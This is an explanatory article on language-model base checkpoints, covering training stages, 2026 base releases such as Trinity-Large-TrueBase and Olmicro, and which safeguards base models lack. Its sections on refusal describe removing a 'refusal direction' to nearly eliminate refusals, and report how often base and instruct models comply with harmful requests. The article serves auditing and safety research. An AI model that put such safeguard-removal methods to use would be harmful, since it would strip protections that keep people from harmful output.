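# Base model checkpoints: what auditors can learn from a language model before instruction tuning, and which safeguards it lacks

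## What is a base checkpoint, and what does later training add?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint. A base checkpoint, or base model, is the copy a developer has after pretraining and before post-training. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the network trains on a vast body of text. Post-training then turns the network into an assistant. The chatbots that the public uses are post-trained models, and most of their users never use the base model directly.

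Auditors care about the stage before post-training because its effects can persist in the finished model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) gave models different pretraining text about AI systems. After identical post-training, the models still differed in how often they chose harmful or deceptive actions. A base checkpoint also gives auditors a baseline for measuring what post-training changed.

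### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

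Pretraining fits the weights to real documents. The correct next token is already there on the page, so nobody has to label anything. The penalty at each position, known as the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and training minimises its average over all T positions:

L = (1/T) · Σ −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

With natural logarithms, the loss in the example is 0.82 if the document continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". If the model gave the right token a probability of 1, the loss would be 0. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and this repeats over trillions of tokens.

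Predicting the next word accurately takes more than grammar. Jurafsky and Martin point out that predicting the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2" requires arithmetic, and completing a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own* requires a fact about literature. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, adds that continuing a story or a forum thread well requires some model of what the people in it believe and want.

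The loss rewards predicting whatever the document's author wrote next, whether that is an answer, another question, an advertisement or a lie, and nothing in the formula refers to a user. Pretraining therefore produces a model that continues documents. According to course slides from UC Berkeley (2026), to get something useful out of a base model, one has to format the request as if it were a web document.

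### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of the training stages because the institute published the data and checkpoints for each stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days, with about 47 spent on the base model and 9 on post-training.

The first stage, pretraining, trained this model on 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly web text, with scientific PDFs and other sources mixed in. The network's predictions are useless at the start, but by the end it can produce fluent text on almost any subject, so most of its general knowledge comes from this stage.

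Mid-training comes next and uses a much smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. The developer raises the share of mathematics, code and other high-quality material and, as *ReMiT* (2026) describes, usually lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) from its plateau to almost zero. Engineers call this annealing, and it helps the model absorb the last data. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also counts extending the context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, as part of this stage. The term "mid-training" is new and lacked a standard definition, so *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) supplied a working one. It also notes that the data often includes text in instruction format.

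Olmo 3's mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens, for example, deliberately included instructions with answers and worked "thinking traces" to prepare the model for post-training. Ettinger and colleagues compared an intermediate mix with and without this material. The model trained with it scored higher on every group of base-model benchmarks, and the average rose from 48.8 to 50.7. Developers thus have an incentive to include assistant-like text in the training data of models they release as "base".

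Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example conversations, each pairing a request with a good response. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but it is computed only on the response tokens, as the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter explains, so the model learns to produce replies rather than predict what users will ask. The learning rate is typically ten to a hundred times smaller than in pretraining. After SFT, the model by default answers a question and then stops.

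In preference training the data are pairs of responses to the same request, one marked as better. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which a user asks how to embezzle money. The preferred response declines and the rejected one begins to explain, which shows how a refusal can enter a model at this stage. There are two common methods:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate reward model to predict which response people prefer. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech describe the next step: an algorithm adjusts the language model to earn a high predicted reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model that came out of SFT. In symbols, it maximises the average of r(x, y) − β · KL, where r is the reward for response y to request x, KL measures how far the two models' probabilities have moved apart, and β sets the price of drifting.
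- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. It uses the pairs themselves to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

Either way, the feedback is on whole responses, whereas SFT corrects the model token by token against a single text. Safety examples are a small part of the training data. Tice and colleagues, who borrowed much of the Olmo 3 recipe, used 2.15 million conversations for SFT, including 150,000 about safety, and 270,000 preference pairs, including 26,000 about safety.

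Reinforcement learning on tasks often comes last. Its training data are problems without example answers to imitate. The language model generates attempts, a program checks them, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or by running code against tests, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. This stage contributes much to the abilities of "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The order is only a convention, since Ettinger and colleagues also trained a variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

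Post-training is all training after mid-training. It produces a post-trained model, which developers also label "instruct", "chat" or "reasoning". A helpful-only model is a post-trained model whose developer has trained it to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. It carries out requests, whereas a base model only continues the text in which a request appears. People sometimes confuse the two because neither has had refusal training.

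An "open-weight" model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever stage of training they come from and whether or not the developer has published the data and code behind them. Olmo 3 is "fully open" because its data and code are public too. An open-weight release may not include the base checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues note that the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen 3 32B without one.

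### The chat template and the system prompt

A post-trained model still continues a sequence of tokens. Software turns the user's conversation into one long text using a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers showing where each message begins and ends and which role wrote it, usually user, assistant or system. The text ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the most probable continuation is a reply. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company whose website hosts most open models, warns that without that last marker a chat model may continue the user's message.

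The system role holds the system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation and that users normally do not see. It can set a persona, a tone or rules, or supply facts such as the date. Some templates include a built-in system prompt. The Qwen2.5 template, which *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) reproduces, identifies the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. So when such a model gives its name, the name may come from the prompt as well as the weights.

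Chat templates differ even among models that share a base. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B both descend from Mistral-7B but use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. The problem can be more serious with a base model, because the markers may be tokens that never occurred in its training. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when prompted in chat format, and concludes that the format comes from post-training.

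That conclusion fits one small model and may not fit others, since it depends on what went into mid-training. When Ettinger and colleagues tried leaving the chat template's special markers in their mid-training instruction data, the resulting models wrote the markers into their own output. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. With the same template written in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. They removed the template and separated the messages with blank lines, so Olmo 3 Base was trained on conversations but not on chat markers.

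### One question, three framings

A base model given only the text "What is the capital of France?" is likely to continue with more questions, such as ones about the capitals of Germany and Italy, in an example from The RLHF Book. This is a sensible prediction because a lone question of this kind often comes from a quiz or worksheet, where more questions follow. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that untuned models, when simply asked a question, tend to repeat it, invent new ones, add background, or give a rambling answer.

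The same question can also be written as a dialogue. The text first introduces a conversation between a person and a knowledgeable assistant, then gives the question as the person's words, and ends with the assistant's name and a colon. "Paris" is now by far the most likely continuation, because in documents of this form an answer comes next. The weights are the same as before, and only the condition in p(next token | preceding tokens) has changed. Even putting "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it is often enough, as Jurafsky and Martin show with a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Marks and colleagues call a base model used this way a rudimentary assistant, and mention an early version that placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. However, the base model may well continue past the answer and write the person's next question too.

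When asked for the capital of France through its chat template, a post-trained model replies that it is Paris and stops. The prompt doesn't need to describe an assistant answering questions, because training has made the helpful assistant the default character in the chat format, and the template puts every request in that format.

A tester who writes a prompt for a base model also chooses which character answers. If the prompt introduced a pupil who always guesses wrong and then asked for the capital of France, the model would be more likely to answer "Lyon", and we couldn't tell from that answer whether its weights encode the right one. Test results from a base model always depend on both the weights and the framing of the prompt.

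Lin and colleagues measured how closely a base model's predictions match the output of its chat version. They gave 1,000 requests to the chat version of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, and checked what the base version would have put next at each position in the responses. The two versions had the same most probable token at 77.7% of positions, and at 92.2% the chat model's token was among the base model's top three. The differences were mostly in style, such as greetings and connectives, and in the wording of warnings and refusals.

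These figures make the base model look somewhat better than it is, because at every position it was continuing text that the chat model had already written, and few contexts would help it more. A small share of tokens can also determine an entire response, since one that begins with "sorry" tends to continue as a refusal. Llama 2 predates the heavy reinforcement learning used to train today's reasoning models, so the percentages may not apply to them.

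Framing also complicates comparisons within a matched pair, meaning a base model and its post-trained version. If the tester prompts the base model in plain text and the post-trained model through its template, both the weights and the format differ, and *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* acknowledges this flaw in its own comparison. *As a Language Model* (2026) uses a cleaner design that runs base and instruct models both with and without the template, which separates the effect of the weights from the effect of the format.

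### Two uses of the word "base"

Many papers and product pages use "base model" for whatever model a project starts from, even if that model has already been through post-training. For example, the *chat templates* page in the documentation of Predibase, a company that offers fine-tuning, lists three sizes of Llama 2's chat model under the heading "Chat Templates for Base Models". A reader who reads that a "base model" refused a request, or that fine-tuning removed its safeguards, should check which checkpoint was involved before drawing any conclusion about pretraining.

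Here, a base model is one that has been through pretraining, with or without mid-training, but not post-training. Because this definition depends only on the training stage, it covers models with quite different training data. Olmo 3 Base qualifies even though its mid-training mix includes instruction data. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, which the company saved before annealing and before adding any instruction data, also qualifies.

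## Which base checkpoints can researchers get, and how raw are they?

Arcee AI has published four checkpoints of Trinity Large, and TrueBase is the earliest. Other developers also released base checkpoints in 2026, ranging from a few hundred million parameters (weights) to nearly 400 billion. Some of them published their training data too. These models differ a good deal in how much assistant-like text they had been trained on when the developer saved them.

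### The Trinity Large release

Arcee had 30 staff and just under $50 million in total capital when it released Trinity Large in late January 2026, according to VentureBeat. The project cost about $20 million, and pretraining took 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. The model has 398 billion parameters, but only about 13 billion are active for each token. This is because it is a mixture of experts, in which most layers contain 256 separate sub-networks and a router picks 4 of them for each token. The model therefore needs little computation for its size, though a researcher still needs enough memory to hold all of it. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives its speed on a server with eight H200 chips, with the weights compressed to 8 bits each, which gives an idea of the hardware an auditor would need.

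According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, the announcement of the release, the model trained on 17 trillion tokens in three phases of 10, 4 and 3 trillion. A data company, DatologyAI, prepared the text. From phase to phase the mix moved away from general web pages toward code, mathematics and science, and toward better material within each subject. The four checkpoints come from different points along the way:

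- Trinity-Large-TrueBase comes from the 10-trillion-token mark. The learning rate was still at its plateau, and Arcee says the model had seen no instruction data.
- Trinity-Large-Base has been through all 17 trillion tokens, annealing, and a further stage that lengthened the text it can take in from 8,192 tokens to about 512,000.
- Trinity-Large-Preview is a chat model that Arcee made from Base with supervised fine-tuning and a short round of reinforcement learning.
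- Trinity-Large-Thinking, which followed later, is a reasoning model for long tasks that involve tools.

An auditor who wants to know what post-training changed should compare Base with Preview, because those two form a matched pair. TrueBase is an earlier checkpoint. It differs from Preview by 7 trillion training tokens, annealing, the longer context and all of post-training, so a difference in behaviour could come from any of them.

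Arcee ran many of the same tests on TrueBase and Base. From TrueBase to Base, the score rose from 48.2% to 65.2% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 51.6% to 66.0% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, it rose only from 81.0% to 83.3%. So the model had learned most of its trivia by the 10-trillion-token mark and gained much of its skill at mathematics and exams later, as the change in the data would lead one to expect. The scores don't separate the effect of the data from that of annealing, because Arcee published no checkpoint that had one without the other.

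Arcee's documents give inconsistent accounts of training. Sirovatka and colleagues give the phases a ratio of 13:4:3, which would put the end of phase one at about 11 trillion tokens rather than 10 trillion. This makes little difference to TrueBase, which was trained only on phase-one data on either account. The documents also conflict on instruction data, which matters more. The model card for the later checkpoint, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, lists its instruction data as "None", but Sirovatka and colleagues report that the context-extension stage contained instruction-style data, including FLAN, a public collection of tasks written as instructions with answers. The card also lists context extension as part of Base's training but later describes the model as having no training beyond the 8,000-token window, so parts of the card appear to be copied from the TrueBase card.

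The technical report is more specific, so it is safer to assume that Base has seen instruction data. The extension stage had only about 117 billion tokens, under 1% of the total, but it came last. Instruction data in a mix of similar size raised Olmo 3's scores.

### "Authentic audits"

Arcee argues in its announcement that most "base" releases include some instruction data, and that this makes it hard to see what a model learned from pretraining. It offers TrueBase to researchers as "a real baseline to probe, ablate, or just observe". VentureBeat went further, writing that TrueBase lets developers in highly regulated industries "perform authentic audits" and do their own alignment training without inheriting a chat model's biases and formatting quirks.

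Part of this is true. A bank could download TrueBase, test it, post-train it on its own choice of data and keep a record of every step. The Apache 2.0 licence permits all of that for commercial use. The bank could then compare its finished assistant with the starting point, which a firm can't do if it builds on someone else's chat model and the base isn't public.

The rest of the claim needs more than Arcee released. To find out why TrueBase has a certain bias, an auditor would want to search the training text, but Arcee published only a description of the 17 trillion tokens. For the same reason, nobody outside Arcee can check that the first 10 trillion contained no instruction data. TrueBase also has biases from the web and from the models that rewrote much of its text. A good result on TrueBase wouldn't clear Preview or Thinking, which had much more training, so a firm that deploys one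 of those has to audit that model. VentureBeat's article describes no actual audit of TrueBase, so its claim concerns what the checkpoint might be used for.

### Degrees of rawness

How raw a base checkpoint is depends partly on when the developer saved it. TrueBase is about as raw as a large modern model gets in this respect, because Arcee AI saved it before annealing, while the learning rate was still high. At a high learning rate each batch still changes the weights a good deal, and Arcee AI warns that the model may show "raw or unstable behaviors". A strange answer from such a checkpoint may be noise that annealing would have removed.

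Most models that developers call "base", including Olmo 3 Base and Trinity-Large-Base, come from the end of mid-training, so they are less raw than checkpoints from before that stage. If one of these models answers a question politely and then stops, the developer may have put examples of that behaviour into the training data, so an auditor can't conclude that ordinary web text produces it.

The amount of text that other models wrote or rephrased is a separate matter, since a developer can add such text at any stage. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of it for Trinity Large, including about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web pages, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 0.8 trillion of code. According to Sirovatka and colleagues, DatologyAI selected high-quality documents, then had models change their format, style or order of contents, for example by making the tone more like a teacher's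 or turning a page into questions and answers.

The technical report breaks the synthetic text down by type and not by phase, so its figures allow only a rough estimate of how much TrueBase was trained on. DatologyAI prepared 20 trillion tokens, of which Arcee used 17 trillion. Phases two and three of the 20-trillion-token mix held 7 trillion between them. Suppose that 8 trillion tokens of the mix were synthetic. If they filled both later phases, 1 trillion would be left for phase one, and TrueBase would have trained on about 0.8 trillion of those. If they all went into phase one, TrueBase would have trained on about 6 trillion. If they were spread evenly, it would have trained on 4 trillion, or two-fifths of its training data. The even spread is probably closer to the truth than either extreme, since Sirovatka and colleagues describe the phases as the same mixture with more mathematics and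 code toward the end.

TrueBase's training data includes web pages recast as questions and answers, though Arcee added no instruction data. The recast pages are meant to convey the content of the originals, so they aren't instruction data in the usual sense, but they repeatedly show the model a question followed by an answer. TrueBase may therefore be readier to answer a bare question than a model trained only on pages as people wrote them.

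VentureBeat notes in Arcee's favour that the rewriting was meant to condense existing text, not to train the model to talk like a larger one. If the rewriting was accurate, the facts come from the original pages. But TrueBase's tone, opinions and habits of answering can come from the rewriting models, which the technical report doesn't name, so the rewriting is a bigger concern for an auditor studying those traits than for one studying TrueBase's factual knowledge.

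Leaving out synthetic data would not make a corpus purely human, because recent copies of the web contain a lot of chatbot output. A base model can even learn refusals from that output. Arcee also built Trinity's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, on a sample that included instruction-following text and reasoning traces. That affects how TrueBase divides up words, and probably little else.

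### Releases that come with more of the record

Researchers had base checkpoints well before 2026. Pythia, a 2023 family of models trained with one recipe at several sizes, came with checkpoints from throughout training. *Introducing Olmicro*, an announcement from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), calls it one of the most widely used suites of its kind and notes that researchers relied on it to study how models memorise text and develop new abilities. But Pythia's largest model does about as well as random guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which TrueBase scores 78%. Ai2 released its first OLMo models in 2024 with data, code and intermediate checkpoints, and Ettinger and colleagues did the same for Olmo 3 in November 2025. VentureBeat's remark that nearly every other "open" release arrives already "warped" by instruction tuning leaves out all of these models.

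The 2026 releases mostly added larger models and more choice. In February, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) came out in base and instruction-tuned versions, along with its multilingual web data and instruction datasets. In August, the Chinese company Ant Group published the base models of its Ling-3.0 family after a developer on Hugging Face asked for one of them, as the technology site 智东西 reported in *开发者要基座模型，蚂蚁真给了！6大训练关键节点同步开源* (2026). Each of the two sizes has three checkpoints: the end of pretraining, the end of mid-training, and the final base. Ant had already released post-trained versions of both sizes, so researchers now have a matching base and post-trained model at each size.

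Unlike Trinity's checkpoints, Ling's let researchers study the selected late data separately from annealing. Developers usually anneal the learning rate while training on that data, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. Ant kept the learning rate up and, after mid-training, took a weighted average of several checkpoints, which has a similar effect to annealing. Researchers can compare the pretraining checkpoint with the mid-training one to see what the late data did, and the mid-training one with the final base to see what the averaging did. But 智东西 mentions no release of the training data, so researchers who find a change may not be able to say which documents caused it.

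IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released six models called K2 Horizon on 3 September. Reuters reports that the largest has 375 billion parameters and that the release includes the training data, the code and intermediate checkpoints. This would make K2 Horizon the only one of these releases to offer a model of Trinity's size together with its data, and so the best one for tracing a large model's behaviour back to its sources. IFM's founder, Eric Xing, claims that outsiders can reproduce the results. Few could afford to try this with the largest model, since Arcee spent $20 million on a project of similar scale.

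Olmicro, which Ai2 released on 30 November, is small enough for retraining experiments. It has five base models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most of them saved every 1,000 training steps. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one server with eight B300 chips. An auditor who suspects that some kind of text causes a behaviour can go back to a checkpoint, remove that text from the training data and train again. This would be a far stronger test than comparing two finished models.

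Small models may not behave like large ones. Ai2 found that a trend line fitted to its four smaller models predicted the largest one's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points, which is encouraging for benchmark averages over a tenfold range of sizes. But Trinity Large is more than a hundred times bigger than the largest Olmicro model, and a behaviour such as deception may not follow a smooth trend at all.

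The most recent release is Prelude 9B, from OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium of universities and companies. The announcement of 2 December, *Prelude 9B*, describes it as "fully open, end to end", with checkpoints from before and after annealing as well as many in between. The consortium set training to save a checkpoint every 2,400 steps, or about every 20 billion tokens. But not all of the training data is public yet. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) cites a footnote in the announcement saying that the consortium is still preparing the data from the final phase for publication. That phase covered about 2 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens, and it is when developers tend to add instruction-style text. For now, researchers can measure what changed between the pre-anneal and post-anneal checkpoints, but they can't look up the data used in that phase.

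In the table, "active" means active per token, and a dash means that the announcement or news report gives no licence.

| Release in 2026 | Parameters | Base checkpoints | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large (January) | 398B, about 13B active | At 10T tokens; final base | Described, not published | Apache 2.0 |
| EuroLLM-22B (February) | 22B | Final base | Multilingual web data published | — |
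| Ling-3.0 (August) | 7.9B, 1.3B active; 124B, 5.1B active | After pretraining, after mid-training, final base | No release reported | — |
| K2 Horizon (September) | Six models, up to 375B | Intermediate checkpoints | Published | — |
| Olmicro (November) | Five models, 275M to 2.7B | Final bases and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints | Published | — |
| Prelude 9B (December) | 9.1B | Intermediate, pre-anneal and post-anneal | Published except for the last 2T tokens | Apache 2.0 |

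Of the releases in the table, TrueBase suits questions about a large model before it sees instruction data, as long as the answers don't depend on knowing the training documents. Olmicro and K2 Horizon are better for questions about the documents themselves.

### Base models that developers withhold or withdraw

Many widely used models have no public base checkpoint. Alibaba published one for Qwen3-1.7B but not for the much larger Qwen3-32B, and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in summer 2025 only in post-trained form. Auditors can download these post-trained models and inspect every weight, but they have no earlier version to compare them with.

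Researchers cannot get even the finished weights of the leading closed models. Reuters notes that OpenAI and Anthropic neither offer their models for download nor disclose the data and techniques behind them. The companies set the terms that determine whether an outsider can examine one of their base checkpoints.

For some years OpenAI let the public use two base models, davinci-002 and babbage-002, but it never released their weights. Users sent text to the company's servers through its API, the interface for outside programs, and got a continuation back. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, in a version from June 2026, lists the steps for ending this access. In October 2024 the company stopped accepting new fine-tuning runs on the two models. In September 2025 it put them on a list of older models with declining usage and scheduled their shutdown for 28 September 2026. Versions that customers had already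 fine-tuned were to follow on 23 October. OpenAI recommended gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5-mini as replacements, but both are post-trained, so they are no substitute for a base model.

OpenAI seems to have kept to the schedule. By November 2026 it no longer listed either model among those awaiting shutdown, although the page has no list of completed shutdowns to confirm this. Microsoft, which sold access to the same models on its Azure cloud service, had already moved away from them. Microsoft's *Legacy models* lists both with a date of 27 January 2025.

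Once OpenAI stops serving davinci-002, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on it or check a published result about it. But anyone who has already downloaded TrueBase's weights could keep using them even if Arcee took the model off its website.

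## Which safeguards does a raw model lack?

Base models have had no refusal training, but many still decline some harmful requests. Their training text contains many examples of people refusing requests, so a refusal is sometimes the most probable continuation. Other protections that users expect from a chatbot are also missing or unreliable, and a careless test can make a base model look safer than it is. Base models also do a few things better than the assistants built from them.

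### Refusing harmful requests

Some base models refuse harmful requests, although researchers commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only in post-training. In 2024, four researchers tested three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B, and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B) and their chat versions, using Vicuna 7B as the chat version of LLaMA. They gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and always took the most probable next token. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%.

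The researchers had to give the base models a conversation to continue, in a format adapted to each one. Qwen's base model worked with the ordinary chat template. Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until they changed the reply's label to "assistant" and added colons. For LLaMA 1, they used Vicuna's format without its system prompt, because the prompt's description of a polite AI assistant might itself have caused refusals.

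LLaMA 1 mattered most to the argument because its training data predates ChatGPT, so it could not have copied ChatGPT's refusals. It still refused about half of the requests, but its replies were short and blunt, whereas Vicuna's were long and moralising. Some were what the researchers called incompetent refusals, in which the model claims that it doesn't understand or can't help, without any sign that it has treated the request as harmful.

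For each model, the researchers also computed a "refusal direction", the difference between its average activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on harmful and on harmless instructions. Adding this direction to the base models' activations raised their refusal rates above 88%. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models but not in LLaMA 1. The researchers concluded that in the two newer models, chat training strengthens a mechanism that pretraining had already produced.

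Critics doubted that the newer models were raw. Alibaba's report on Qwen2 states that its pretraining included instruction data and text from earlier Qwen models, and the critics suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to make unsafe output less likely. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, then tested Pythia 12B, whose training data is public. It refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain user-and-assistant format. When they added Vicuna's system prompt, it refused all of them, although many of the refusals were incompetent.

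Pythia's 13% refusal rate fits the critics' suspicion that many of the refusals in newer base models come from training on curated or assistant-like text. It doesn't prove it, because Pythia is also a weaker model and often produced nonsense. The jump from 13% to 100% is easier to interpret because the weights stayed the same. It shows that a base model's refusal rate is meaningless without the prompt that produced it.

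Du, Li and colleagues (2025) cite the 2024 experiment in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* and counted refusals in a similar way, by their opening phrases. Llama-3.1-8B's base model refused 21 of 100 harmful requests. A version with only supervised fine-tuning refused 99, and Meta's Instruct version refused 98. Supervised fine-tuning alone can therefore make a model that only occasionally refuses harmful requests refuse almost all of them.

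They also found that the base model's refusal direction differed from those of the post-trained models. Removing the Instruct model's own direction cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction instead left them at 95%. Transfer from base to post-trained models therefore largely fails, which doesn't contradict the 2024 result that directions from chat models work in base models. An auditor who finds the mechanism behind a base model's refusals may not have found the one behind the finished assistant's refusals.

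Post-training doesn't guarantee refusals either. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in a benchmark. The label "instruct" means that a model was trained to follow instructions, so buyers still have to test whether it refuses harmful ones.

### Obeying the system prompt

Companies that build products on a chatbot rely on the model to follow the system prompt when it conflicts with a user's request. A bank's system prompt might forbid investment advice, and the model should then not give any, even if a customer asks. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes that developers typically enforce this order of priority through dedicated alignment training, which a base model hasn't had.

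A base model treats a system prompt as the opening of a document. Pythia's refusals show that an opening can have a strong effect, but nothing gives it priority over later text. If the user's message contradicts the system prompt, the model continues with whatever is likely in such a document, which could be an assistant following the system prompt or one following the user.

The available scores come from post-trained models, some of which do badly. *IHEval* (2025) tests how models handle conflicting instructions. Llama 3.1 70B averaged between 14 and 17 out of 100, whether or not the prompt spelled out which instructions took priority. On the safety tasks, GPT-4o scored about 93 and Llama less than 30. If a large post-trained model can fail this often, a base model is unlikely to reliably prioritize the right instructions without that training.

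### Keeping one identity

A base model has no default identity and writes in whatever voice the text suggests. In an example from *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), the prompt asks for a creative solution to an overworked student's problems. Neither the Llama-3.1-8B nor the Gemma-3-12B base model wrote as the person answering. Llama added another question to the exercise, and Gemma wrote as the examiner and promised partial credit for good ideas.

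There seem to be no direct measurements of how long a base model keeps one identity. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who had to work around the problem. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used a program to filter out replies in which base models invented new questions after answering, because this happened so often. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, dropped OLMo-2's base model from a two-turn test because it stopped answering in the required form on the second turn.

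A hostile answer from a base model may therefore belong to a character it has just switched to.

### Stopping at the end of a turn

Base models often answer correctly and then keep writing. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a checkpoint that did this on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, following its answers with text that looked like another web page. This happened because the token that marks the end of a text appeared in the model's input during training, but the loss never covered predicting it, so the model had no direct training in when to stop.

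That explanation applies only when developers leave the end token out of the loss. But even a model that has learned where documents end may keep generating text after it answers a question, because answers usually come in the middle of a document.

Base models can also stop too soon. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* reports that coding prompts ending with the marks that close a block of code often got an empty reply, probably because these marks tend to end a text. The researchers had to delete the marks to get any code. Lin and colleagues found that a few sample exchanges in the prompt help a base model answer without repetition or irrelevant text, so a tester can partly make up for the missing training.

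A base model's tendency to keep writing past the end of its reply also affects safety tests. The model may decline a request, write the user's next message itself and then answer that message. A program that checks only the opening words would record a refusal and miss any harmful text that follows.

### Avoiding toxic or private text

The pretraining loss rewards a model for predicting an insult or a home address whenever the training document contains one. Base models can also reproduce passages they have memorised, including personal details. The main protection at this stage is removing such text from the training data. Google filtered unsafe text and certain personal information out of Gemma 2's training data, but few developers publish enough of their data for an auditor to check how well the filtering worked.

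Preference training later teaches models to avoid toxic text, but it may not remove their ability to write it. Du and colleagues cite earlier work on direct preference optimisation, which found that the parts of the network that promote toxic text stayed in place and the model had learned to bypass them.

How often base models produce toxic or private output depends heavily on the prompt, so it is hard to give a single rate. The refusal tests give a rough idea of how little a base model restricts its output. In the tests by Du and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's base model didn't open with a refusal on 79% of harmful requests. Some of those replies were probably useless or off topic, so the rate of harmful answers was likely lower.

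### When an irrelevant reply counts as safe

A base model can fail to produce harmful text because it ignores the request. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) gives an example of a base model answering an insult by praising a new track by a New Zealand band. A test with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" would have to count that reply as safe.

Suppose a tester sends a base model 200 harmful requests. The model declines 40, answers 80 and goes off topic on the other 80. The tester could truthfully report that the model failed to comply with 60% of the requests, even though it refused only 20%. Of the 120 replies that were on topic, 80, or 67%, complied.

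Now suppose a post-trained model stays on topic every time, declines 100 of the requests and answers the other 100. Its non-compliance rate is 50%, so it looks less safe than the base model, even though it declined two and a half times as many requests. A tester can avoid this mistake by reporting the numbers of off-topic responses, refusals and answers separately.

Leaving out the off-topic replies means the two models are no longer compared on the same requests. The base model may have stayed on topic mainly for requests in a familiar format. An off-topic reply is also weak evidence of safety, because a better prompt might get a harmful answer from the same weights.

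In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) sent 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language, to what they call a base model. Its refusal rate was 100%, but Gemini, which they used as a judge, rated the language of 96.2% of these refusals as low quality and only 0.4% as high quality. The researchers read some of the replies and found that the model frequently hadn't engaged with the prompt at all. They attribute the perfect refusal rate to the model's weak Hausa.

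The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained, so the result doesn't show how base models behave. But the same scoring problem can affect any model that is weak in the language of the test. Lemofouet and colleagues then trained four versions of the model on Hausa safety data, and all four also had a refusal rate of 1.000, even though the quality of their Hausa differed considerably.

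The figures for 200 harmless prompts need more caution. The original model refused 9.6% of these and had a helpfulness score of 0.256, with partly helpful replies earning half a point. The judge could label each reply only as helpful, partial or refused, so the 90.4% that were not refused should have brought the score to at least 0.45. One of the two figures must be wrong or rest on a different count.

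### Predicting what people do

Psychologists and social scientists have begun to use language models as stand-ins for human participants, usually choosing post-trained models because they are easier to prompt. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is the right choice. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a string such as "seaplane" was a real English word and another if it wasn't.

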